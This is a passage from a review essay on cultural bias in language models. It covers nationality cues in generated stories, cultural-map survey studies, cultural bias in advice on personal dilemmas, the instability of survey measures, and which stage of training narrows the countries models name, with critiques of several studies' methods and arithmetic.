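Bhatt and colleagues tested how much of the local character of stories lies in single words. They asked five models to write stories for children of 193 nationalities on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, or 120,625 in total. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the nationality, then hid the words most strongly associated with each country. On GPT-4o mini's stories, the classifier's F1 score was 0.968 with no words hidden and fell to 0.005, the level of random guessing, once they had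 hidden 11% of the vocabulary. For the other models, which included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, they had to hide between 9% and 17% to reach that level.

The masked stories may still have contained local detail. The classifier was trained on complete stories, so it may have relied on names and missed subtler clues once the names were removed. A classifier trained on the masked stories might have detected them.

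Bhatt and colleagues also counted the four-word sequences that the stories had in common. After masking, GPT-4o mini's stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared only 2.1% of their sequences, and two stories for the same nationality shared only 2.5%. Apart from the masked words, then, changing the nationality made little difference to the wording. The same sentences also recurred with different names in them. A boy "became a role model" in stories for 192 nationalities, and he "loved to play" baseball, cricket, hockey or soccer, depending on the country. Children's stories written by people are also formulaic, and the study included none for comparison.

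Adding local words to such a story can make the stereotypes worse. One of the recurring sentences names the hero's school, and in a South Korean version the school is called Hanbok, after the traditional dress. The sentence has room for one word that signals Korea, and the strongest signals are the things foreigners already know. In GPT-4's stories about India, pupils in Rajasthan wore festive *angrakhi* and *lehenga* to school, and a school in Kerala had a group for *Kathakali*, a highly specialised form of dance. An instruction to "add more local colour" could easily produce more details like these without changing the plot.

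The local words can also be insulting, though the evidence is thin. Bhatt and colleagues compared the words with a list of stereotypes that people had rated from −1 (not offensive) to 5. El Salvador and Ecuador both scored 2.67 for GPT-4o mini's stories, among the ten highest scores. Each rating on the list is the average of three people's scores, and 2.67 is 8 divided by 3, so each country's result may come from a single word.

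### A score that rewards regional keywords

*Advancing Equitable AI* (Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo, 2025) is the only one of these studies devoted to Latin America. The researchers chose 54 questions from Reddit forums about the region, on subjects such as colonisation and corruption, and had 12 Latin Americans answer them. They combined these answers into two sets and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Grok and four open models that were already old when the study appeared: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, BLOOM-7B and Llama-2-7B.

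The models used more Latin American keywords than people did. The average was 0.292 for ChatGPT and 0.125 for Grok, compared with 0.062 and 0.021 for the two sets of human answers. Mora-Reyes and colleagues call this superficial overuse. But ChatGPT's figure is doubtful because the researchers had it answer all the questions at once by filling in a file. Its answers averaged 20 words, and the reported ratio of different words to total words implies that all 54 answers together contained only about 80 different words, so ChatGPT must have repeated nearly the same sentence many times. The open models had more room for keywords because their answers averaged 164 to 476 words, while people's averaged 27 or 45. Grok's figure is the best evidence of overuse because its answers were about as short as people's and much more varied than ChatGPT's.

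The models also differed from people in tone. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the median scores of the two human sets were −0.85 and −0.96, while ChatGPT and Llama-2 both scored 0.99 or higher. Mistral-7B, a base model with no preference training, also scored 0.99, while Zephyr-7B, a post-trained version of the same model, scored −0.67. These last two scores are evidence against one possible explanation for the positive tone, that raters reward pleasant answers.

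Mora-Reyes and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on the 54 questions and their human answers. They report that its "cultural expressiveness" rose by 42.9%, from 0.49 to 0.70, on a measure of their own:

CE = 0.3 × K + 0.3 × (1 − ΔS) + 0.4 × Sim

K is the frequency of regional keywords, ΔS is the difference in tone from the human answers, and Sim is the similarity in meaning. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements on just ten questions. More keywords always raise the score, even though the researchers consider too many keywords a fault.

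The printed formula doesn't give the reported results. Before training, K was 0.111, ΔS was 0.979 and Sim averaged 0.356, for which the formula gives a CE of 0.18, not the reported 0.49. After training, it gives 0.39, not 0.70. On this calculation, more than four fifths of the improvement comes from tone, so gloomier descriptions alone could have produced most of it.

Mora-Reyes and colleagues say they tested the model on 50 new questions, but its scores before training match those on the original 54 to three decimal places. They also describe no human answers to the new questions, which are needed to calculate the differences in tone and meaning. The 42.9% is therefore not usable evidence that fine-tuning helps. Some of the untrained model's errors are obvious without a score. For example, when asked about Suriname, Mistral-7B credited the country with Sachin Tendulkar, the Indian cricketer.

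### When people write with a model's help

Models can also remove local character from text people have written. In another everyday task, Arunasalam and colleagues supplied a note containing Pittsburgh slang, such as *yinz* for "you all", and asked for a version with "proper grammar". People kept the regional words 76% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never kept them in 100 attempts, and Llama 3.1 405B kept them 6% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2 kept them 70% to 100% of the time.

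The request was ambiguous because some people consider *yinz* improper and others consider it correct in Pittsburgh. The models differed greatly, which suggests that erasing regional words is not inherent to language models. The test used a single note in English and models from 2024, so it cannot show what a current model would do to *vos* in an Argentine's letter.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether a model changes what people write. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey whenever the writer paused. The writers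 could accept a suggestion with one key or keep typing.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Agarwal and colleagues measured similarity in meaning and style on a scale where 1 means identical, and the average similarity between the two countries' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A classifier guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which had little to do with food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

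Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because GPT-4o supplied about half of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% of those in the Americans'. To measure how far each group had moved towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions moved the Indians towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and they are less certain than the statistical tests make them look, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts by the same 118 people as independent.

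The evidence that people changed their choices is weaker. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about sushi, while none of the 24 without them did. If the suggestions had no effect, all three people who chose sushi would still be in the group with suggestions about one time in five. The share who chose Christmas hardly differed, at 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without. Most people ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked.

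The suggestions seem to have changed the details more than the choice of subject. One Indian who wrote without suggestions described Malabar biryani, from the south-west of the country, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and a date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and "aromatic basmati rice". An essay on Diwali written without suggestions mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the honouring of cows. One written with suggestions still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but GPT-4o had added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could also describe Christmas.

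## Whose values models express in surveys and in advice

A model advising the user in Bogotá on whether to put her career before her parents' wishes has to weigh the two, because local facts cannot settle the question. Its training may have taught it to weigh them as people elsewhere would. Researchers have mostly studied whose values models express by giving them questionnaires written for people.

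### Placing a model on a map of countries

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask representative samples of people in dozens of countries the same questions. One is whether "greater respect for authority" would be a good thing, a bad thing or something the person doesn't mind. Researchers can ask a model the same question, usually after telling it to answer as "an average human being", and compare its answer with people's.

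Two political scientists built the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map from ten of these questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride. A statistical technique turns each country's ten answers into two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate, x, runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical coordinate, y, runs from traditional values, which stress religion and obedience, to secular values.

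A model's answers give it a position on the same map, and the distance between any two positions is

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and the smaller GPT-4o mini at (6.05, −1.72). The two models are about 3.05 map units apart.

### Five GPT models close to northern Europe

Tao, Viberg and colleagues established this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of people in 107 countries and territories. They asked the models the questions in English and, for all but GPT-3, averaged the answers over ten wordings of the instruction.

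All five models came closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, while GPT-4's nearest neighbours were Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. Tao and colleagues list the three nearest countries for each model, and the United States is not among them for any model. Luther and Brown used a different survey and found a lean towards the United States, so which country the models most resemble seems to depend on the questions.

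Latin American countries fall between the extremes. GPT-4o's distance from Uruguay was about 1.57, compared with an average of 2.42 for all countries. Uruguay is unusually secular for the region, so most of its neighbours are probably further from the model. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces the 2023 map, on which the Latin American zone lies mainly in the traditional half. That zone includes the Philippines because the zones group countries by values as well as geography.

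GPT-4o's position near Finland is also odd because the instruction asked it to answer as an average human being, and people on average do not answer like Finns. The model's answers were therefore wrong as a description of people in general, whatever they imply about its advice.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local values in 71% of the countries, but moved them further away in some countries it had matched well by default.

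| Country | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | GPT-4o's distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The model may have exaggerated whatever it associates with the Finns and the Swiss. Even when the prompt named the country, the model's average error was as large as the distance between its default answers and Uruguay's.

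### What newer models do

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test in 2026 with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell on the self-expression side, but their vertical positions varied widely, from −1.72 to 3.96. That side of the map is not exclusively Western, since it also includes Uruguay.

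Asking a model to answer as someone in a particular occupation does not shift the values it expresses far. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open models, including Llama 4 and two versions of GPT-OSS, answer as members of 234 occupations. When the answers were averaged by field of work, most of the averages stayed on the self-expression side, many of them around Protestant Europe.

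A model's country of origin is a poor guide to whose answers it will match. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared small open models from the United States, Poland and China with survey respondents in those three countries, and no model did best on its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of all. They also describe an earlier study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, in which seven models agreed most with people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland. So a Latin American country can rank near the top, depending on the questions and the measure.

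*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how naming a country affects the answers of four newer models. The researchers asked each model 101 survey questions in seven languages, with thirteen combinations of language and country, including Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's answer and the full spread of people's answers. The table shows what percentage of this gap each kind of prompt closed, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The percentages are calculated from the paper's averages, and a negative figure means that the gap grew.

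| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| "The user is from this country" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| "Predict such a person's answer" | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

No single answer could close the whole gap. If 62% of Mexicans choose one option, a model that picks that option still differs from the other 38%. The differences between the rows are more informative. GPT-5.4 came much closer to local opinion when asked to predict it than when told only where the user lived, so it had information that it did not use in the second case. Colombia was among the countries where asking for a prediction helped most. But mentioning the user's country is not the same as asking for its typical opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position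 on whether it should change the answer.

Models seem to have become fairly good at predicting national opinion. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries bunched together near the middle of almost every scale. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each option. The models generally put countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but lagged several years behind them. They also rarely reproduced cases where a country's values had changed direction. Asking for percentages may explain part of the improvement, because a single answer cannot express disagreement within a country.

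### Advice on ten personal dilemmas

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use. Some researchers have therefore tested models on situations closer to everyday life. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, turns the survey items behind the cultural map into scenarios.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice directly by putting ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a family presses the user to accept an arranged marriage. In another, a husband expects his wife to give up her job. Every dilemma ended with "What should I do?"

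For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with an added sentence such as "I am from Mexico", and in English with the same added sentence. For the United States, they received only the English version without that sentence. This produced 840 answers. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

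| Country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
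| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |

The advice was on the individualist side of the scale for every country except India, where it was close to the middle. Dilemmas in Spanish got nearly the same kind of advice as those in English, but when the user mentioned Mexico, the average fell by half a point. Mentioning Brazil had no such effect. Mexicans who named their country therefore got advice about as group-minded as the Chinese did, while Brazilians got advice more like the Germans'. Each figure averages only 30 answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap of 0.75 between Mexico and Brazil is large. The ratings cannot show whether Mexicans and Brazilians themselves differ that much.

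Jeripity Venkata tried to answer that question by comparing the advice with the World Values Survey, and concluded that the models were 0.76 points more individualist than people in the same countries. This figure is unusable because the audit mislabels four of the five survey questions behind it. For example, it treats question 71 as a measure of attitudes to authority, but in the questionnaire that question asks how much confidence people have in the government. It treats question 75, which asks about confidence in universities, as one about gender roles.

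The audit's arithmetic is also wrong. It gives Mexico the maximum score of 5.00 on question 71, which under its stated formula would mean that every Mexican respondent had no confidence at all in the government. It gives the United States 4.10, but the same formula gives about 3.56 when applied to the answers listed in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data. The audit's finding that models overestimate how group-minded the Japanese are is based on the same scores.

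The ratings in the table don't depend on the survey, but the two rating models were given each user's country and could have rated the same advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. The Nigerian and American prompts that didn't mention a country were identical, and their average ratings were 4.17 and 4.23, so this information made little difference there.

The way the dilemmas are framed is a more serious problem. In most of them, the user wants one thing and the family or community wants another, so supporting the user counts as individualism. In one, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended a therapist and the family objects. A model that recommends therapy is repeating the doctor's advice, whether or not it favours individuals over families. A version in which the user's mother asks for advice would help show whether the models favour individuals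 or just whoever is asking.

### The same advice in two families

In one of the audit's dilemmas, the user is an eldest child with a job offer abroad that would transform their future. Their parents are ageing and need regular support, and the younger siblings can't manage alone. Relatives say the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but the user can see that they are struggling.

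Suppose a model tells the user to take the job, arrange professional care, agree with their siblings on how to divide the work fairly and try not to feel guilty about having their own life. This could be sound advice for a family in Munich. The parents have pensions and insurance that helps pay for a carer, and they would hate to be the reason their daughter stayed.

In a village in the Guatemalan highlands, the parents may have no pension and no carer nearby, which would make the central recommendation useless. The remark about guilt is worse, because it treats the daughter's duty as a feeling she should get over. The daughter there takes it for granted that she owes her parents care and wants to know how best to provide it.

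Telling her to stay could be just as insensitive. Many families in Guatemala live partly on money from relatives abroad, and taking the job may be the best way to look after everyone. A reply that recommended the job for this reason would put the family first, but a rater might still see it as individualist because it advises her to go abroad. A good adviser would find out who could be with the parents every day, what the new salary would pay for and what the parents would accept.

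The World Values Survey includes a suitable question for this dilemma, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, but the audit did not use it. If, hypothetically, 80% of Guatemalans agreed that they do, we still would not know whether this family agreed or whether its members thought sending money counted as care.

### Whether there is a stable value to measure

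Models' survey answers can depend so much on how a question is asked that some researchers doubt they reveal values at all. People's answers also depend somewhat on how an interviewer asks the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They changed the format without changing what the questions meant, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by having the models reply with the text of an option instead of its number.

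The 15 countries in the comparison, which included Brazil and Mexico, typically differed by 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The format changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than that. A researcher who listed the options from "not at all important" to "very important" could therefore have reached a different conclusion about which country the model resembled.

A questionnaire can also make a model appear to have a preference that it may not have. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when the model had to favour one of two countries. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison.

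Nguyen and Ahmad's results also suggest that the method is imprecise. A friendlier or more combative instruction moved one model, Mistral-7B, by as much as 2.41 map units. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released two months apart, were 3.05 units from each other, further than GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. Two such closely related models probably don't differ in values more than GPT-4o and a typical country do.

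Some of the evidence for instability is weaker than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes must have been small. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a ratio of noise to signal for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

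The ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases, so researchers often cannot use the survey to distinguish one model from another. The ratio is much weaker evidence about any bias the models share. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer, the variation between them would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, even though the bias would be obvious.

The best reply to Khan and colleagues is that different methods point in the same general direction. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side, and changes of tone tended to move them further that way. In the dilemmas, models gave free-form advice instead of choosing numbered options, and the advice leaned towards the individual in nine countries out of ten.

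This reply has limits, because less direct tests can be unstable too. Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of job application letters, one rewritten in an individualist tone and the other in a collectivist one. The models' preferences changed significantly when the instruction cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. People in those roles might reasonably prefer different letters, but the result shows how much the setting can matter. The audit of advice used only one wording for each dilemma, so it could not test for this effect. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, also found that the difference between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next.

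The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the tested models tended to favour self-expression and personal choice, but not a claim such as "GPT-4o has Finnish values" or a ranking of models by their distance from Mexico.

### Whether a model should match the local majority

A better survey could show exactly how much a model's answers differ from Mexican opinion, but somebody would still have to decide whether to reduce the difference.

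The case for local fit is strongest when a model writes for someone. Tao and colleagues point out that many people use English at work but want to express their own values in it. If a model adds attitudes they don't hold, their colleagues may misjudge them. Advice has to fit as well, since a recommendation that would break up the user's family or rely on services that don't exist locally is bad by almost any standard. Power is also a concern, because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, supply the models that people all over the world consult about marriage and parents, and those people had no say in the defaults.

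None of this requires a model to follow the national majority, whose values are hard to identify and a poor substitute for the user's own. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) lists Spanish as the only language of the latest World Values Survey questionnaire in Bolivia, Ecuador and Guatemala, where millions of people speak Quechua, Aymara or a Mayan language. Opinions also change, so a model with the time lag that Daryani and colleagues found would hold people to values that their country had already begun to abandon.

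Majorities can also be unjust. One World Values Survey question is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In a country where most people agreed, a model that mirrored their view might advise an unemployed woman not to apply for jobs. This is the main argument for giving models some principles that hold everywhere, and human rights are the obvious candidate.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) looked for a conflict between cultural variety and human rights in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. They measured how closely each model's answers to World Values Survey questions resembled those of WEIRD countries. Other models judged whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less WEIRD, were 2% to 4%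 more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights. Some models agreed, for instance, that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs rises with cultural representation, but five models are too few to show that. BLOOM and Qwen differ from the GPT models in many ways besides culture, including how their developers trained them to avoid offensive answers. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, which were also among the models tested. A manual check found that the judgements were 91% accurate, so the errors could be larger than the difference between the models. All five models are also old by December 2026 standards.

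The study provides little evidence about Latin America. It did not use the American Convention on Human Rights, the region's own treaty. Its definition of "Western" excludes Chile and Argentina, although they meet the other WEIRD criteria. Zhou and colleagues themselves mention Costa Rica as a country outside the WEIRD group with strong protection of rights. Whether moving a model towards Costa Rican opinion made it less respectful of rights would depend on the opinion.

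Shared principles also leave most personal questions open. Human rights rule out forced marriage, but they don't settle whether an eldest child should take a job abroad. On such questions a model can describe several views without choosing one. It could explain why one family would see leaving as abandonment and another as a sacrifice for everyone's benefit. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) similarly argues that evaluators should look at the whole distribution of values a model expresses instead of a single verdict.

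Offering several views also has drawbacks. A user in distress may need a recommendation more than a range of opinions, and a list that begins "In Latin American families..." can turn into a set of stereotypes. Presenting a husband's control over his wife as one reasonable view among others would also be wrong.

The best approach depends largely on the task. Someone who asks what most Colombians think about caring for parents should get the national figure, even if it offends the model's developers. A letter should express the views of the person who signs it. For personal advice, the user's own values and circumstances are a better starting point than the national average, and human rights can set limits on what the model recommends. The woman in Bogotá would probably have to answer a question or two about her parents first, but she would then get advice based on her own situation rather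 than the typical Colombian or Finnish answer.

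## Which stage of training narrows the choice of countries

A model's default choice of countries could come from its pretraining text, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning or the ratings in preference training, and developers would have to change different data in each case. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) looked for the stage responsible. They asked models about culture without naming a place and recorded which countries the models chose.

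The CROQ dataset (Culture-Related Open Questions) has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from legends to commodity markets, each in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 prompts. In one, the model must say briefly what values shape family life "in region/place" and choose the place itself. The test covered eight assistants, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, none of them among the strongest models of December 2026. GPT-4o mini then extracted the countries from each answer and was 98% accurate in a manual check of 264 answers.

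Most answers named a country where the language of the question is official. Across the eight models, the share of such answers ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan and the United States were named most often. Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, while Gemini named each of them 1,493 times. Even in English, Japan came first, with 2,893 mentions in 10,560 answers, compared with 2,028 for the United States.

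The instruction forces the model to choose a country, which a chatbot could normally avoid. Wang and Suresh similarly required a single answer. Giving an example is also different from guessing where the user lives. A person told to describe traditional crafts anywhere in the world might well pick Japan too, and the study has no human answers for comparison. The subject clearly affects the choice, since Japan dropped to third or fourth place on politics and history.

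### Mexico, Spain and the rest of the Spanish answers

In Spanish, 66% of the answers named a Spanish-speaking country. Mexico received 2,852 of those 6,935 mentions, or 41%, although it has only about a quarter of the world's native Spanish speakers. The study's appendix also lists Spain and Peru as frequent choices but gives no totals for them. The 66% therefore doesn't show that the models often mention Honduras, for example.

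The assistants mentioned Spain less often, relative to Mexico, than web text alone would predict. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label the places in CulturaX, a large collection of web pages for pretraining. Of the Spanish documents with cultural content and a labelled place, 31.5% concerned Spain, 13.5% Mexico, 12.5% Argentina, 4.5% Colombia and 4.0% Chile. If the assistants had named countries in those proportions, Spain would have had about 6,700 mentions, 2.3 times as many as Mexico. Only 4,083 mentions were left for Spain and other countries combined.

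How often the assistants named Japan is even harder to explain by counting pages. Japan is not among the five most common places in either the Spanish or the English part of CulturaX, so its share must be below 4.0% in Spanish and 3.4% in English. The assistants named it 843 times in 10,560 Spanish answers (8%), and the English rate was 27%. Their developers may have used other web collections, but probably none with eight times as much about Japan as CulturaX.

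### Naming more countries but favouring fewer

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted how many different countries each model named, and used normalised entropy to measure how evenly it spread its mentions among them:

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

Here K is the number of countries named and pᵢ is country i's share of the mentions. E is 1 if all the countries have equal shares and close to 0 if one of them has nearly all the mentions.

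Suppose a model names five countries 20 times each, so that E is 1. After more training, it names one country 70 times, another 20 times and ten others once each. The number of countries has risen from 5 to 12, but E has fallen to 0.42 because two countries account for 90 of the 100 mentions.

E can also fall when the answers have hardly changed. If the model names its original five countries 19 times each and five new ones once each, E drops to 0.79, although the answers are slightly more varied than before. E drops because its formula divides by ln K, which is larger when the list of countries is longer. Raising K to the power E undoes the division and gives an effective number of countries, which is the number of equally common countries that would be just as varied. It falls from 5 to 2.8 in the first example and rises from 5 to 6.1 in the second.

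### Before and after post-training

To compare training stages, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked base models and the assistants built from them the English questions. For OLMo, a family of open models, they could also test the version with supervised fine-tuning but no later training, which is the middle figure in the table. The effective numbers are calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Countries named | Normalised entropy | Effective number |
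|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 39 → 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 43 → 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 39 → 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 35 → 22 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 25 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 27 → 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 24 → 33 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 29 → 40 |
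| OLMo 2 7B | 102 → 151 → 158 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 | 49 → 24 → 26 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 88 → 151 → 161 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 | 31 → 26 → 37 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 114 → 145 → 124 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 | 33 → 27 → 22 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 114 → 121 → 127 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 | 33 → 24 → 27 |

Normalised entropy fell in eleven of the twelve models and barely changed in Gemma 2 9B. The effective number fell in only nine. By this measure, both Gemma assistants and the finished OLMo 2 32B were more varied than their base models. In all four OLMo models, supervised fine-tuning changed entropy more than any other stage. The later stages reversed a little of that change in three of them and added to it in OLMo 3 7B.

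Post-training increased mentions of Japan in all eight models above the OLMo rows, from an average of 148 to 341 per 1,320 questions. Mentions of the United States rose in four of these models and fell in the other four. Mexico's average dropped from 34 to 14 and Brazil's from 43 to 33. In Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310, almost level with its 321 for Japan. That increase does not fit Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' description of a homogenising effect that overrides a model's origin.

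### Different prompts for base models

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they needed a different prompt with four worked examples, two of which involved choosing a country and answering a question about it. The researchers discarded answers that repeated one of those countries, but seeing two example countries may have made the base models' choices more varied. The base models also failed to give a usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, compared with 13 for the assistants. Llama 3.1 70B's base version failed on 783, so its high entropy is based on well under half of the test.

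To check whether the prompt caused the difference, the researchers gave three OLMo assistants the same prompt as the base models. The United States and Japan remained prominent, so the prompt cannot explain all of it, although it affected the two 7B models more than the 32B one. All of this work was in English, and nobody has shown at which stage models came to favour Mexico in Spanish.

### What pretraining contributes

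A separate result from CROQ points towards pretraining. The eight assistants tended to name more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84. They named an average of 136 countries in Spanish, which makes up 4.4% of the crawl, and 38 in Amharic, which makes up 0.003%.

The correlation concerns how many countries the models named, not how evenly they chose among them, so it doesn't contradict the comparison of training stages. It also can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training, because all eight models were finished assistants and a language with plenty of web text probably has plenty of post-training data too. Hindi and Catalan have nearly equal shares of the crawl, at 0.19% and 0.17%, but the models named 56 countries in Hindi and 121 in Catalan. Perhaps they named more in Catalan because it is similar to Spanish and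 French.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence because the researchers could search the text their model had learned from. They asked OLMo-7B to write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model included more characteristic items for cultures that were common in its pretraining text, and none for some rare ones. It also inserted extremely common items regardless of the culture, which is one source of the generic descriptions readers complain about.

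But more text about a culture does not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested models in Arabic and English on 58,086 names of foods, places, people and other things from Arab and Western cultures. When asked to find the place name in an Arabic passage, Llama 3.3 70B found 80.7% of Arab names and 95.6% of Western ones. With the same passages in English, it found 98.6% and 99.9%.

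A shortage of Arab names in the Arabic text can't explain this, because models did best on names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a web collection and worse on those that appeared more than a million times. Many of the very common names are also ordinary words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". "Lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no second meaning, so the Western dish is easier to recognize. On frequent Arab place names with other meanings, even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models reached nearly 90% on frequent Arab place names without other meanings. Words from Persian and other languages written in Arabic script caused similar confusion.

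Naous and Xu also found that models did worst on names that the software stores as a single token, especially if the same token serves for an ordinary word. One such name in Spanish is *once*, which means "eleven" but in Chile is also an evening meal with tea and bread. A model could see *once* millions of times and still learn little about the meal. Naous and Xu did not test Spanish, so it is unknown how common such confusions are in Latin America.

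Changing how software splits words into tokens may not be enough to remove an accuracy gap between dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested nine models on Standard American English and African American English, with the text split into single characters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens and received single characters only in the test, so tokenisation could still have caused some of the gap during training.

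### Fine-tuning on a few cultural examples

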